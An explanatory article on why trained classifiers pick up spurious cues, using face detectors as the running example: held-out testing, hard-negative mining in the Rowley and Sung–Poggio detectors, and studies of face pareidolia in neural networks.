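# Why trained classifiers learn the wrong cue: face detectors, dataset assumptions and the choice of hypothesis

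## What a classifier learns from labelled examples

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input to a category, for instance an e-mail to "spam" or "not spam". In machine learning, a training procedure rather than a person derives the rule for this from examples that people have labelled. The rule can fit every one of those examples while relying on a cue its makers never had in mind.

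A face detector is a classifier that labels each small window of a photograph "face" or "not a face". Suppose it correctly labels the faces of two people in a holiday snapshot, but also labels as a face a patch of wall where two screw holes sit above a crack in the plaster. The wall is a false positive, because the classifier outputs "face" where there is none. Several different faults could cause this error, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the detector learned its rule.

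### From examples to a rule

*Neural Network-Based Face Detection* (Rowley, Baluja and Kanade, 1998) describes a face detector small enough to follow in full. It examines greyscale windows of 20 by 20 pixels. To find larger faces, the program repeatedly shrinks the photograph and scans it again at each size, so a picture of 320 by 240 pixels yields 246,766 windows.

In supervised training, every example comes with its right answer. The three researchers collected nearly 1,050 faces, marked the eyes, nose and mouth of each by hand, lined the faces up, and made fifteen slightly turned, shifted, resized or mirrored copies of each. That gave them about 16,000 windows labelled "face". The negative set had about 9,000 windows labelled "not a face", most of them bits of scenery that the partly trained detector had wrongly classified as faces.

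Training also requires a family of possible rules. Here, that family comes from a neural network with a fixed pattern of connections, each with an adjustable number called its weight. The smaller of the two networks the paper analyses has 2,905 connections. Each setting of the weights gives a different rule for turning 400 pixel values into one output between −1 and 1, and an output above zero counts as "face".

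A loss then scores each candidate rule on the examples. The simplest loss counts errors. Training generally uses a smoother relative that also registers how far an output lies from its target (1 for a face, −1 for anything else), because a bare count of errors usually stays the same when a weight changes by a hair, and so gives no hint which way to change it. In symbols, training looks for weights θ that make

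$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

small, where $x_i$ is the i-th window, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta$ the rule that the weights produce and $\ell$ the penalty on a single example. The algorithm starts from random weights, works out for each one whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, moves them all a little in the lowering direction, and repeats until the loss is low.

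That formula has no term for eyes or noses. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains more generally that, because the loss doesn't depend on which attribute of the input a prediction is based on, a classifier will rely on any attribute that correlates strongly with the label, if that attribute is the easier one to learn.

### What a held-out test can show

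A low loss on the training examples proves little, because a large enough network could simply store them. Researchers therefore set some labelled examples aside at random, keep them out of training, and measure accuracy on them afterwards. Suppose these held-out examples come independently from the same process as the training examples (i.i.d., or "independent and identically distributed"), and nobody changes the classifier after seeing them. Hoeffding's inequality then guarantees that the accuracy on $n$ such examples differs from the true accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With 10,000 held-out windows, the measured accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy with at least 95% probability.

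The inequality holds for any rule, even an absurd one. It bounds how often the rule's answers are right on inputs from that process, but doesn't show why they are right.

"The same process" also has to mean the same proportion of faces to non-faces. In the training set of Rowley and colleagues, faces outnumber non-faces by almost two to one. Their main test set, 130 photographs from the web, newspapers and television, has 507 faces among 83,099,211 windows. A classifier that wrongly accepted one non-face window in a thousand would score very well on a held-out part of the training set, but would report about 247 faces in a single small photograph with nobody in it. *Project 5 / Face Detection with a Sliding Window*, a student exercise from Georgia Tech, reports a similar problem. Its face classifier reached an accuracy of 0.999 on training windows, about 40 per cent of which were faces, but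 on whole photographs it produced 175 correct detections and some 392 false ones. (The 0.999 is a training score, so memorising may also have contributed.) The version that Rowley and colleagues preferred did far better, finding 86.2 per cent of the faces in their test set with 23 false detections, or one per 3,613,009 windows.

A distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced the training data and the process that produces the inputs a classifier receives in use. The proportion of faces can change, as above, and so can their appearance. On a second test set, most of the people whose frontal faces the detector missed wore glasses that reflected light into the camera. The training set had no such pictures, and the network had learned to rely on the eyes being darker than the rest of the face.

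### Cues, and what chooses between them

A cue is a property of the input that a classifier's rule can use, such as dark eyes. The intended cue is the one the makers want the classifier to use. For a face detector, it would be something like eyes, nose and mouth in their proper arrangement on a head. A spurious cue is correlated with the label in the training data, but not reliably where the classifier is used. Two dark spots side by side on a paler background would be a spurious cue if few of the non-face training images happened to contain that pattern. A detector using this cue would separate nearly all the training faces from nearly all the training non-faces, but it would also classify a wall with two such spots as a face.

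When both rules fit the examples, which one the classifier learns depends on the learning method's inductive bias, meaning whatever leads it to one rule rather than another that fits the training data equally well. Designers add some of this bias on purpose. Rowley and colleagues limited certain units in their network to a horizontal stripe, 20 pixels wide and 5 high, so that these units could respond to a mouth or a pair of eyes. They also evened out the brightness and contrast of every window beforehand, which makes a rule like "faces are bright" nearly impossible to learn. Neither choice prevents the network from learning to detect the two dark spots instead, and the stripe-shaped units seem rather well suited to doing so.

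In a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network did very well on new pictures with the same placement but fell to random guessing when location no longer matched the category, which showed that it had learned the location rule. This outcome depended on the network's design as well as the data. The network was fully connected, with a separate weight for every pixel position. The researchers note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have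 learned the location rule. In *Shortcuts*, an essay for a general audience in The Gradient, three of them write that location and shape are both valid solutions to the problem as posed, and that only people have a reason to expect shape.

### Three failures that look alike

The detector may have fired on the wall because it memorised its training set. In that case its rule amounts to a list of the training windows, and its output on anything new is close to arbitrary. Geirhos and colleagues class such rules as "overfitting" solutions, which fit the training examples but fail on held-out examples from the same source, so an ordinary held-out test detects them.

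A detector that has learned a spurious cue still does well on held-out windows, because they come from the same data as the training windows and the cue goes with the label in both. A larger held-out set only makes the estimate of that accuracy more precise. Exposing the cue requires an input where it doesn't match the label, such as a star in a corner where moons usually appear, or a wall with paired holes. Geirhos and colleagues call tests on data that differ systematically from the training data in this way out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) tests.

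A classifier can also fail because someone has tampered with the picture. An adversarial example is an input that a person has built to deceive a particular classifier, typically by searching for a change that flips the output but is too small for the eye to notice. A detector with excellent accuracy on ordinary photographs can still fail on adversarial examples, because the attacker searches for inputs that ordinary photography would almost never produce.

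These failures can overlap. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus and colleagues, 2023) lists adversarial changes and spurious features as separate ways in which a classifier with a good test score can fail in use. Geirhos and colleagues think the two are partly connected, because the tiny adversarial changes alter patterns that are invisible to people but highly predictive in the data, and a network that relies on such patterns has already departed from what its makers intended. Memorising and spurious cues can also occur together. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) points to evidence that networks with a great many weights may memorise the few training examples that lack the spurious cue and use the cue for all the rest. Researchers do not always keep the terms separate either. The 2024 survey by Ye and colleagues uses "overfitting"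 for a classifier that has picked up a biased pattern, although a held-out test from the same biased source would not reveal the problem. It is better to use the held-out test to distinguish memorising from reliance on a spurious cue, since a remedy for memorising, such as more examples from the same source, can leave the classifier still relying on the cue.

### Spurious for what purpose

A spurious association exists in the data, so a classifier that uses it is not wrong about the data. The term "spurious" is misleading because it suggests that the association is illusory.

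Steinmann and colleagues define "spurious" relative to a task. Some features of the input are relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and a correlation between any other feature and the label is spurious. Their running example is a set of bird photographs to be sorted into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so the background predicts the label well, but a landbird beside a lake is still a landbird. If the task were to sort the same photographs by habitat, the background would be the relevant cue and the bird's shape the spurious one. In face detection, Rowley and colleagues listed a stylised drawing of a face among the faces their system missed, so for them the drawing was a proper target. For a lock that should open only to a living person, detecting the same drawing as a face would be a false positive.

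A correlation can be spurious in this sense even when the data were collected properly. Steinmann and colleagues call the correlation between waterbirds and lakes world-induced, since waterbirds do live on water. They call a correlation sampling-induced if it exists only in the dataset, as when every waterbird picture happens to carry a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does. For a detector with wider windows, shoulders below a face would be a world-induced cue, while a plain studio backdrop behind every training face would be sampling-induced.

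### Shortcuts and Clever Hans

One name for this problem is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early twentieth century. Hans was responding to involuntary cues from the people around him, and he could not answer when he could not see the questioner's face. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) defines the effect as correct predictions based on the wrong features, which standard validation does not catch. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) cites an image classifier that recognised "horse" by a watermark on the photographs, and shows that other classifiers produce false positives when such a feature appears without the object it usually accompanies.

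Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" for any decision rule that scores well on the usual benchmarks but does not carry over to "more challenging testing conditions", such as those of the real world. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey by Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), starts from the data instead. It describes correlations between the labels and non-essential features of the input, such as background, texture or secondary objects, and calls them spurious because they "tend to change with shifts in real-world data distributions".

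A shortcut is a rule that some classifier has learned, and one finds it by testing that classifier, whereas a spurious correlation is a relation between features and labels that one can look for before training anything. A dataset can be full of spurious correlations even if a given classifier uses none of them. Both definitions also depend on human purposes. Geirhos and colleagues make this explicit by measuring the learned rule against an intended solution, which they admit is "in the eye of the beholder". The 2026 survey leaves it implicit in the word "non-essential", since whether a background is essential depends on the question someone is asking. Usage is still unsettled, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) aims to unify lines of work that have developed under separate names.

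The formal definition in Ye and colleagues' 2024 survey requires a spurious attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label. Their example is an attribute that occurs in two classes of the training set, so a classifier relying on it must get some examples wrong. Steinmann and colleagues object that a spurious correlation can be perfect, which matters for the case of the wall. If every training face has two dark spots and no training non-face has them, the attribute predicts the label without exception. The 2024 definition then does not cover it, and the classifier is not penalised on any training example for using it.

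## How a face detector is taught what is not a face

Whether a detector learns to reject a wall with two dark spots depends largely on whether its negative examples include such patterns. Choosing negative examples is also harder than collecting faces.

### Why the negatives are the hard half

Upright faces seen from the front are similar enough that about a thousand examples represent them reasonably well, but no collection of that size can represent everything that isn't a face. Sung and Poggio (1994), in *Example-based Learning for View-based Human Face Detection*, point out that any square window in any image is a valid non-face example, as long as it doesn't frame a face. Some of these windows look like faces even to people. The paper includes one that resembles a face in isolation but is clearly something else when its surroundings are visible. A detector that examines one small window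 at a time can't use those surroundings to tell the difference.

The rarity of faces also makes the error rate on non-faces critical. Let $\pi$ be the share of windows that contain a face, $t$ the share of faces the detector finds, and $f$ the share of non-face windows it wrongly accepts. The share of its detections that are correct is then

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

In the main test set of Rowley and colleagues, $\pi$ is 507 in 83,099,211, or about one in 164,000. (This counts one window per face, although a detector usually fires on several neighbouring windows around each face.) A classifier that is wrong on one non-face window in 10,000 would make about 8,310 false detections on the set's 130 pictures. Even if it found every face, fewer than 6 per cent of its detections would be correct, and its error rate on non-face windows would have to fall to about one in 164,000 for half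 of its detections to be correct.

System 11, the version the researchers preferred, found about 437 faces and made only 23 false detections, so about 95 per cent of its detections are correct. Most of the work in the paper goes into reducing the error rate to this level.

### Preparing the faces

Rowley and colleagues aligned the training faces with a program that computes the average positions of the marked eyes, nose and mouth, then rotates, shifts and resizes each face to bring its marks as close as possible to that average. The program recomputes the average from the adjusted faces and repeats these steps until the positions settle, which happens within five rounds.

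The program then slightly disturbs this alignment when it makes the fifteen copies of each face, rotating them by up to 10 degrees, resizing them by up to 10 per cent and shifting them by up to half a pixel. The detector has to tolerate such variation because it scans a picture in whole-pixel steps and shrinks it by a factor of 1.2 between scans, so a real face will rarely sit exactly where the training faces do. However, larger rotations in training produced too many false positives for the detector to be usable, according to Rowley's doctoral thesis (1999), which describes the system at greater length.

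Even the face examples, the easier half of the data, can lack variety. In one experiment in the thesis, Rowley trained on only 27 people, with 100 variants of each face under random simulated lighting. The resulting pair of networks found 50.5 per cent of the faces in the main test set. When he used the same 27 people with light from the front only, the figure fell to 5.1 per cent. Too little variety among the faces leads to missed faces, which a tester with a labelled set of photographs will notice quickly. Gaps in the non-face examples are harder to notice, because they lead to false detections only on pictures that happen to contain whatever was missing.

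### Collecting the detector's own mistakes

Rowley and colleagues did not try to assemble a representative set of non-faces in advance. They collected most of them during training, with a procedure adapted from Sung's work:

1. Generate 1,000 images of random pixels and label them "not a face".
2. Train the network to output 1 for the faces and −1 for the non-faces.
3. Run the network over a picture of scenery that contains no faces, and collect every window for which the output is above zero.
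4. Pick up to 250 of these windows at random, add them to the negative set, and go back to step 2, starting from the current weights.

The windows collected in step 3 are hard negatives, meaning negative examples that the current classifier wrongly accepts. Nobody has to label them by hand, because the scenery contains no faces and so every detection in it is a mistake.

In the first round the network only has to tell faces from something like television static, and presumably many rules can do that. Its mistakes on real scenery then eliminate many of those rules. As training continues, the easy mistakes disappear and the remaining ones look more like faces. The paper shows some of these late examples, and a few have a vaguely face-like pattern of light and dark, though none closely resembles the training faces. According to the researchers, such examples force the network to learn the precise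 boundary between faces and non-faces.

A typical training run used about 8,000 negatives, chosen from the 146,212,178 windows in 120 scenery pictures, or roughly one window in 18,000. Each round added at most 250 negatives, so reaching 8,000 took at least 32 rounds.

A random sample of 8,000 windows would have been nearly useless by comparison. One of the finished networks in Rowley's thesis makes a false detection on one test window in 89,546. If its error rate on scenery is similar, a random sample of 8,000 scenery windows would contain 0.09 of its mistakes on average, so most samples would contain none. A search through all 146 million windows would find about 1,600.

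### Choosing hard examples or using them all

Selecting negatives this way trains the detector on a very different distribution from the one it is used on. The training described in the thesis also distorts the proportion of faces. Each batch of 100 examples contained about 50 faces and 50 non-faces, because a batch drawn in natural proportions would usually contain no faces. Rowley calls this "theoretically the wrong thing to do", but adds that such techniques often work well in practice. As a result of this training, an output of zero doesn't mean that a face and a non-face are equally likely.

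Rowley also tried the more orthodox alternative, training on all the scenery windows and correcting for the artificial balance afterwards. The correction uses Bayes' theorem. Rescale the network's output to run from 0 to 1 and call it $q$. If the network has learned well from equal numbers of faces and non-faces, $q$ estimates the probability of a face in a world where half of all windows are faces. In a world where the share is $\pi$, the probability is

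$$\frac{q\pi}{q\pi+(1-q)(1-\pi)},$$

which exceeds one half exactly when $q>1-\pi$. Rowley counted 27 neighbouring windows as hits for each training face and so estimated $\pi$ at 1 in 20,984. On the network's own scale from −1 to 1, the output then has to exceed about 0.9999 before the detector should report a face.

The detectors trained on everything made fewer false detections but missed more faces. A pair of them found 71.0 per cent of the faces in the main test set with 5 false detections, whereas the pair trained on hard negatives found 86.0 per cent with 31. Averaging the outputs of the two networks trained on everything gives a fairer comparison, because the number of false detections is then similar. This found 75.7 per cent of the faces with 25 false detections, still ten points behind the pair trained on hard negatives. (The thesis combines detections by slightly different rules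 from those in the 1998 paper, so its figures for System 11 differ a little.)

The experiment shows that, on the computers of the time, 8,000 well-chosen negatives could produce a better detector than 150 million unselected ones. It does not show that hard negatives are better in principle. Rowley suspects that the exhaustively trained networks had too little training, since a single pass over some 150 million windows took nearly a day on a four-processor supercomputer. His estimate of $\pi$ may also have been off.

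### Near misses in other detectors

The procedure comes from Sung and Poggio, who also used the collected mistakes in a second way. Their detector treats each window of 19 by 19 pixels, with the corners masked off, as a point in a space of 283 dimensions, one for each remaining pixel. Six clusters represent typical faces. Another six, built from the collected mistakes, represent "near misses", non-face patterns that lie close to the faces. A small neural network classifies a window by its distances from the twelve clusters.

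To find the near misses, the two researchers built a detector with only face clusters, ran it on a large set of random images, and gathered 6,189 patterns that it wrongly accepted. On a test set of 23 mostly cluttered pictures with 149 faces, the full system found 79.9 per cent of the faces with 5 false detections. When they replaced the six near-miss clusters with six more face clusters, it found 69.6 per cent with 74 false detections, so describing the near misses helped more than describing faces in greater detail.

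Sung and Poggio's final classifier trained on 4,150 face patterns and 43,166 non-face patterns, about ten non-faces for every face, whereas Rowley and colleagues trained theirs on more faces than non-faces. Rowley, Baluja and Kanade compared the two systems in an earlier paper, *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*, on the same 23 pictures, in which they labelled six additional faces. Their strictest version found 78.1 per cent of the faces with 3 false detections, and Sung and Poggio's system found 76.8 per cent with 5. The systems differ in too many ways for this to settle how many non-faces a detector needs, but a fivefold difference in the number of non-faces evidently mattered less than one might expect.

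The effect of the proportion also depends on the learning method. Sung and Poggio tried a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each window the label of the most similar training example. On a set of easy portraits it found only 65.1 per cent of the faces, against 96.3 per cent for the neural network. They attribute this to the ten-to-one ratio of non-face to face examples. Non-face examples are so much denser near the boundary between the categories that a new face is likely to have one as its nearest neighbour.

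In 2001 Paul Viola and Michael Jones built the search for hard negatives into the structure of their detector. The detector is a cascade, a series of classifiers that must all accept a window for it to count as a face. Each later classifier trains on non-face windows that all the earlier ones wrongly accepted. Many later deep-network detectors select hard negatives within each training step. They compute the loss on many candidate regions and adjust the weights using mainly the negatives with the highest loss.

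### Requiring two networks to agree

After training on hard negatives, Rowley and colleagues' individual networks still made hundreds of false detections on the test set. Most of the remaining improvement, to one false detection in 3.6 million windows, came from combining the networks' outputs.

A network tends to fire several times around a real face, at neighbouring positions and sizes, while false detections are more often isolated. The program can therefore require several detections close together, merge them into one, and discard any weaker detection that overlaps the result. It can also accept a window only if two separately trained networks both fire on it.

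The second rule helps only if the networks make different mistakes. The two networks trained on the same faces with the same algorithm, but they started with different random weights and random-pixel images, went through the scenery pictures in a different order, and had different numbers of internal units. Each network's negatives come from its own mistakes, which widens these small differences. If one network accepts a lot of tree bark early on, it will receive many pieces of bark as negatives and learn to reject them. The other network may never receive any bark and may be learning to reject windows in buildings instead.

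The figures below come from Rowley's thesis and refer to the main test set.

| Detector | Faces found | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 alone | 91.3% | 928 |
| Network 2 alone | 92.7% | 853 |
| Either network fires, with merging | 90.1% | 167 |
| Both fire on exactly the same window | 87.0% | 156 |
| Each network's detections merged, then both must agree approximately (System 11) | 86.0% | 31 |
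| Both fire on the same window, and several such detections lie close together | 81.9% | 8 |

Requiring the networks to agree removes more than four-fifths of the false detections but lowers the share of faces found by about five percentage points. The drop can be much larger. On a smaller test set of 42 pictures, Rowley and colleagues found that a strict combination cut false detections to 4, from 507 and 385 for the separate networks, but also reduced the share of faces found from about 89 per cent to 69 per cent.

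Judging by the table, the researchers seem only partly right that the networks will rarely agree on a false detection. If the two networks' mistakes were statistically independent, the expected number of windows on which both were wrong would be 928 × 853 / 83,099,211, or about 0.01. The actual number is 156, about 16,000 times as many. Network 2 also makes about one in six of Network 1's false detections, at exactly the same position and size.

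Some of those windows may look a lot like faces at 20 by 20 pixels. But the two networks were also trained on the same faces and the same 120 scenery pictures, so any gap in those images affects both. Requiring the networks to agree removes errors specific to one training run, but it is much less effective against errors caused by a wrong cue that the shared data allow both to learn.

### What the networks had learned to use

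To find out which parts of a window mattered, Rowley and colleagues divided it into 100 squares of 2 by 2 pixels. Across a set of face and non-face windows, they replaced one square at a time with random noise and measured how much the network's error rose. Noise over the eyes raised the error most, followed by noise over the nose and then the mouth. The eyes also seemed to matter most in photographs. The system could still detect a face with one eye visible, though less reliably, and Rowley and colleagues report that it rarely detected one with both eyes covered.

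This is partly reassuring, since eyes are part of the intended cue. But the test shows where in the window the network gets its information, and gives little evidence about which pattern it responds to there. Noise in that region would affect both a network that recognises eyes and one that responds to two dark patches at eye height.

The misses on people with reflecting glasses fit the cruder description rather well, since a person would easily recognise those faces. In the same test set, the detection rate was generally a little higher for heads turned 15 degrees from the camera than for those facing it, even though the training faces were mostly frontal.

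Rowley and colleagues trained their detector only on photographs of real faces, but it also detected hand-drawn faces in several test pictures. Sung and Poggio show a picture in which their system detects real and hand-drawn faces "equally well", although drawings were among the faces it most often missed in their harder test set.

Nothing in the training procedure prevents the detector from accepting drawn faces, even where a drawing should not count as a face. The search for hard negatives can find a mistake only if the pictures it scans contain its cause. Rowley took most of his 120 pictures from an online archive, where he searched for the keyword "Scenery", and they showed things such as trees, mountains and buildings. If they contained no cartoons, a rule that accepts cartoon faces would not have increased the network's training error, however many rounds of training it went through.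 The same is true of any everyday object that has a face-like arrangement of parts but did not appear in the pictures.

Rowley could have added drawings to the scenery and let the same procedure collect them as negatives. Sung and Poggio write that further training on wrongly classified patterns easily corrects both false detections and missed faces. That may well be true of the patterns somebody has found, but finding them requires knowing in advance, or discovering in use, which pictures to scan.

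## What makes a face detector fire on objects

People often see a face in an electrical outlet, a coffee stain or a cloud, which is called face pareidolia. In *Seeing Faces in Things*, Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) collected about five thousand photographs of such objects. They measured how well a modern face detector detects these illusory faces, then changed its training examples to see which changes made it detect more of them.

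### The Faces in Things dataset

The pictures come from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned images from the web. Hamilton and colleagues searched it with CLIP, a neural network that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, using phrases such as "pareidolia" and "accidental faces". They discarded duplicates and any picture containing the face of a real person or animal. A single annotator drew a box around each illusory face and recorded, among other things, how hard it was to spot, what it most resembled, and whether it seemed accidental or deliberate. The researchers then checked the annotations by hand.

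Searching by phrase favours striking examples, because it mostly finds objects in which somebody has already noticed a face. The annotator judged only 47 per cent of the faces to be accidental. A detector that doesn't fire on these pictures presumably wouldn't fire on most ordinary walls and outlets either.

### A modern detector on object faces

The researchers tested RetinaFace, a deep-network detector that ranks among the best on WIDER FACE, a standard collection of 32,203 photographs with 393,703 human faces. The faces vary widely in size, pose, lighting, make-up and expression. The researchers used two versions of the detector, both already trained on WIDER FACE. One was built on a small network, MobileNet, and the other on a larger network, ResNet50.

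The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 per cent. To compute it, one ranks a detector's boxes by confidence and accepts them in order, starting with the most confident. At each step, precision is the share of accepted boxes that match an annotated face, and recall is the share of annotated faces found so far. Average precision is the mean precision over all levels of recall. Here the annotated faces are illusory, so detecting one counts as a success rather than a false positive.

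Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on new examples. Here it took ten passes through the data, with about 90% of the pictures coming from the new set. The rest came from WIDER FACE, so that the detector could still find human faces. The table shows the average precision on object faces after each kind of fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuned on | MobileNet version | ResNet50 version |
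|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| More human faces (control) | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Object faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal and object faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

The second row is a control, fine-tuned in the same way but on the original human faces. The fine-tuning used a different optimiser and learning rate from the original training and added ten passes, and any of these changes might have raised the score whatever the pictures showed. The control's score rose by only 1.9 and 0.8 percentage points, so the procedure explains little of the much larger rises in the rows below.

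The average precision of 7.9 per cent doesn't measure how often the detector fired on the objects. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (Chen, Soydaner and Saunders, 2026) counted detections directly on the same collection. RetinaFace fired on 51 of 4,522 cropped face regions, or 1.1 per cent. The rate was 2.5 per cent where the annotator had seen a human-like face and 0.7 per cent elsewhere. These rates aren't comparable with the table because the paper used another build of RetinaFace and ran it on cropped regions.

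Although all the positive examples in WIDER FACE are human, the detector rarely fires even on objects that people readily see as faces. These results count against the idea that the false positive on the wall occurred because a detector trained only on human faces accepts anything with two eyes and a mouth. The negative examples can come from photographs of parades, concerts and traffic as well as scenery, which may partly explain why the detector rarely fires on face-like objects. Hamilton and colleagues did not vary the negatives separately, so their experiment can't confirm this.

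### Widening the positives to animals

The researchers used AnimalWeb, a collection of 22,451 animal faces from 334 species, for the third row of the table. They write that adding animals roughly doubled the detector's ability to find object faces and closed around half the gap between training on human faces and training on object faces. The second claim is true only of the larger network, where adding animals accounts for 11.8 of the 23.5 points between the control and the detector fine-tuned on object faces. For the smaller network, it accounts for 6.9 of 24.1 points, or 29 per cent.

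Hamilton and colleagues explain the effect by the variety of animal faces, which differ in colour and structure far more than human faces. A rule broad enough to cover them all is likely to cover some objects too. Conversely, fine-tuning on object faces improved the detection of animal faces more than any other change they tried. They suggest that human pareidolia may have a similar origin in the need to notice animals, and point out that rhesus monkeys also look longer at objects with faces. This is a hypothesis about evolution, and an experiment on detectors can show only that such a mechanism is possible.

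Their further evidence, from inside the network, is weaker. In a plot of the network's internal responses, animal faces and object faces cluster together, apart from human faces. But this network had been fine-tuned on both animals and objects, so the plot is weak evidence of how similarly a detector trained only on human faces responds to the two.

The control also doesn't rule out that some of the improvement comes from animal pictures being framed like pictures of face-like objects. Both probably tend to show one large face, whereas WIDER FACE has about twelve faces per photograph, many of them small. Fine-tuning on large, solitary human faces would have tested this, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

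The researchers also altered the human photographs instead of adding new kinds of face. Motion blur, random noise, artificial fog and a Sobel filter each raised the score slightly, and most other corruptions did not raise it at all. The Sobel filter keeps mainly the edges in a picture and is known to reduce a network's reliance on texture. Since it raised the score only slightly, a preference for skin-like texture is probably not the main reason the detector ignores object faces.

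Adding variety to the positive examples can help a detector find unusual faces, but the result for animals shows that it can also make the detector fire on things that only resemble faces. Indiscriminate firing doesn't explain the rise, because boxes in the wrong place lower average precision. The paper doesn't report how often the detector fine-tuned on animals fires in ordinary photographs, so the effect on false positives in practice is unknown.

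### Face-selective units in networks trained on objects

A network can also become sensitive to faces without any human faces in its training set. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) started with 1.28 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection used to train object classifiers. They removed pictures showing the faces of people or other primates, as well as cartoons and human-like artwork. They first used an automatic filter, then had two people check the pictures, and either person could reject a picture. They trained AlexNet, an early deep network for classifying objects, on the remaining 662,619 pictures.

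They then showed the network faces and 204 categories of objects, and looked for channels that responded most strongly to faces. (A channel is a group of units that apply the same filter at every position in the picture.) They found such channels, but these separated faces from objects less sharply than those in a network trained on the full collection. Since the screening removed only primates, the faces of dogs and other animals may have helped these channels form.

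Some selectivity for faces exists even before training. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) found that in networks with random weights, an average of about 250 of the 43,264 units in one layer responded significantly more to faces than to other images.

To detect faces, a network with face-selective units still needs a rule that turns the outputs of many units into a decision. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) added this rule in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*. They took five networks trained to classify objects, froze all the weights except those in the last layer, and trained that layer to separate real faces from objects. Between 10 and 20 per cent of the units feeding into it tracked faces. The classifiers labelled 13 to 20 per cent of 300 photographs of objects that look like faces as faces, compared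 with 5 to 7 per cent of ordinary objects.

Zhao and colleagues state that the networks had never been exposed to human faces, because ImageNet's faces were blurred. This is doubtful, because Xu and colleagues had to screen faces out of the 2012 version of ImageNet. A second experiment avoids this problem by using a smaller collection from which research assistants had removed all people. When the researchers also removed the animals, three of the five networks still labelled object faces as faces significantly more often than they did ordinary objects. The differences were a modest 5 to 11 percentage points, and all five networks performed poorly, labelling 24 to 41 per cent of ordinary objects as faces.

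Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, compared five networks of the same design trained on different tasks. Networks trained to categorise objects represented object faces partly like real faces, while those trained to tell people apart but not to categorise objects barely did. They also covered parts of each picture to see which affected the classification, and found that only the network trained on both tasks relied on an object's "eyes" when labelling it a face. The test used only 32 object faces, but it agrees with the animal experiment in one respect, since networks trained only on human faces showed the least pareidolia.

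Features that respond to face-like objects thus seem easy to obtain. Whether a detector fires on those objects depends on how it learned to weigh such features, and therefore on both its positive and negative training examples.

### A model of faces in random patterns

Hamilton and colleagues also asked why people see faces in some random textures and not in others. Their model consists of a random process that generates images and a detector that compares each image with a face template.

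An image can be written as a sum of simple patterns called modes, which range from broad patches of light and dark to fine stripes. The random process gives mode $i$ a strength drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The template has strength $a_i$ in the same mode, and $\gamma_i$ sets how far an image may depart from $a_i$ before it stops looking like the template. Averaging over all the strengths that the random process can produce gives

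$$P(a_i)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(\sigma_i^2+\gamma_i^2)}}\;e^{-\frac{a_i^2}{2(\sigma_i^2+\gamma_i^2)}}.$$

The model treats the modes as independent, so the value for a whole face is the product over all $M$ modes:

$$P(a)=\prod_{i=1}^{M}P(a_i).$$

(Strictly, these are probability densities, so what matters is where they rise and fall.)

The formula for a single mode shows why random images of intermediate complexity are the most likely to match a face template. $P(a_i)$ is largest when $\sigma_i^2=a_i^2-\gamma_i^2$ if the magnitude of the template's strength $a_i$ exceeds the tolerance $\gamma_i$, and when $\sigma_i=0$ otherwise. Random variation in a mode therefore makes a match more likely only if the template is strong there. In the researchers' template, as in most natural images, the coarse modes are strong and the fine ones weak. A random image with only the coarsest modes is too simple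 to form a face, while one with many fine modes contains detail that spoils the match.

A second model replaces the template with features. Suppose a face needs two eyes, a nose and a mouth, each in its own region, and that each region contains on average $\lambda$ features of each of these four types, scattered at random. A region passes if it has exactly one feature of the right type and none of the other three, which has a probability of $\lambda e^{-4\lambda}$. All four regions pass with a probability of

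$$P=\lambda^4e^{-16\lambda}.$$

This probability also has a peak, at $\lambda=1/4$, where a region contains an average of one feature, counting all types. The peak is only about one in 14,000, but if all 246,766 windows in Rowley and colleagues' small photograph showed such a texture, about 18 would still pass by chance.

To test the prediction, the researchers asked 14 people to count the faces in random noise images. The images had nine levels of fine detail, set by the width of a filter, and each person gave 270 answers. They reported the most faces at a filter width of 16, and fewer in both smoother and more detailed images. They still took time over the most detailed images, so they had apparently not given up on them. The fine-tuned versions of RetinaFace, tested on 5,000 noise images, and the much older detector by Viola and Jones also fired most at moderate complexity.

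The agreement supports the general idea more than the particular formulas. Both models predict a peak somewhere in the middle, so finding one can't show which model is right. The researchers also fitted the Gaussian model's parameters to the human data afterwards. Participants were also told to count faces, which may have led them to report more than they would otherwise notice.

### Whether a "yes" depends on the face-like pattern

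A classifier that labels an outlet as a face may not have responded to the two holes and the slot. Chen and colleagues tested this with six general vision models, which had to classify each object face as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. Three of the models gave the label "human" to 45 to 56 per cent of the faces that the annotator had considered non-human.

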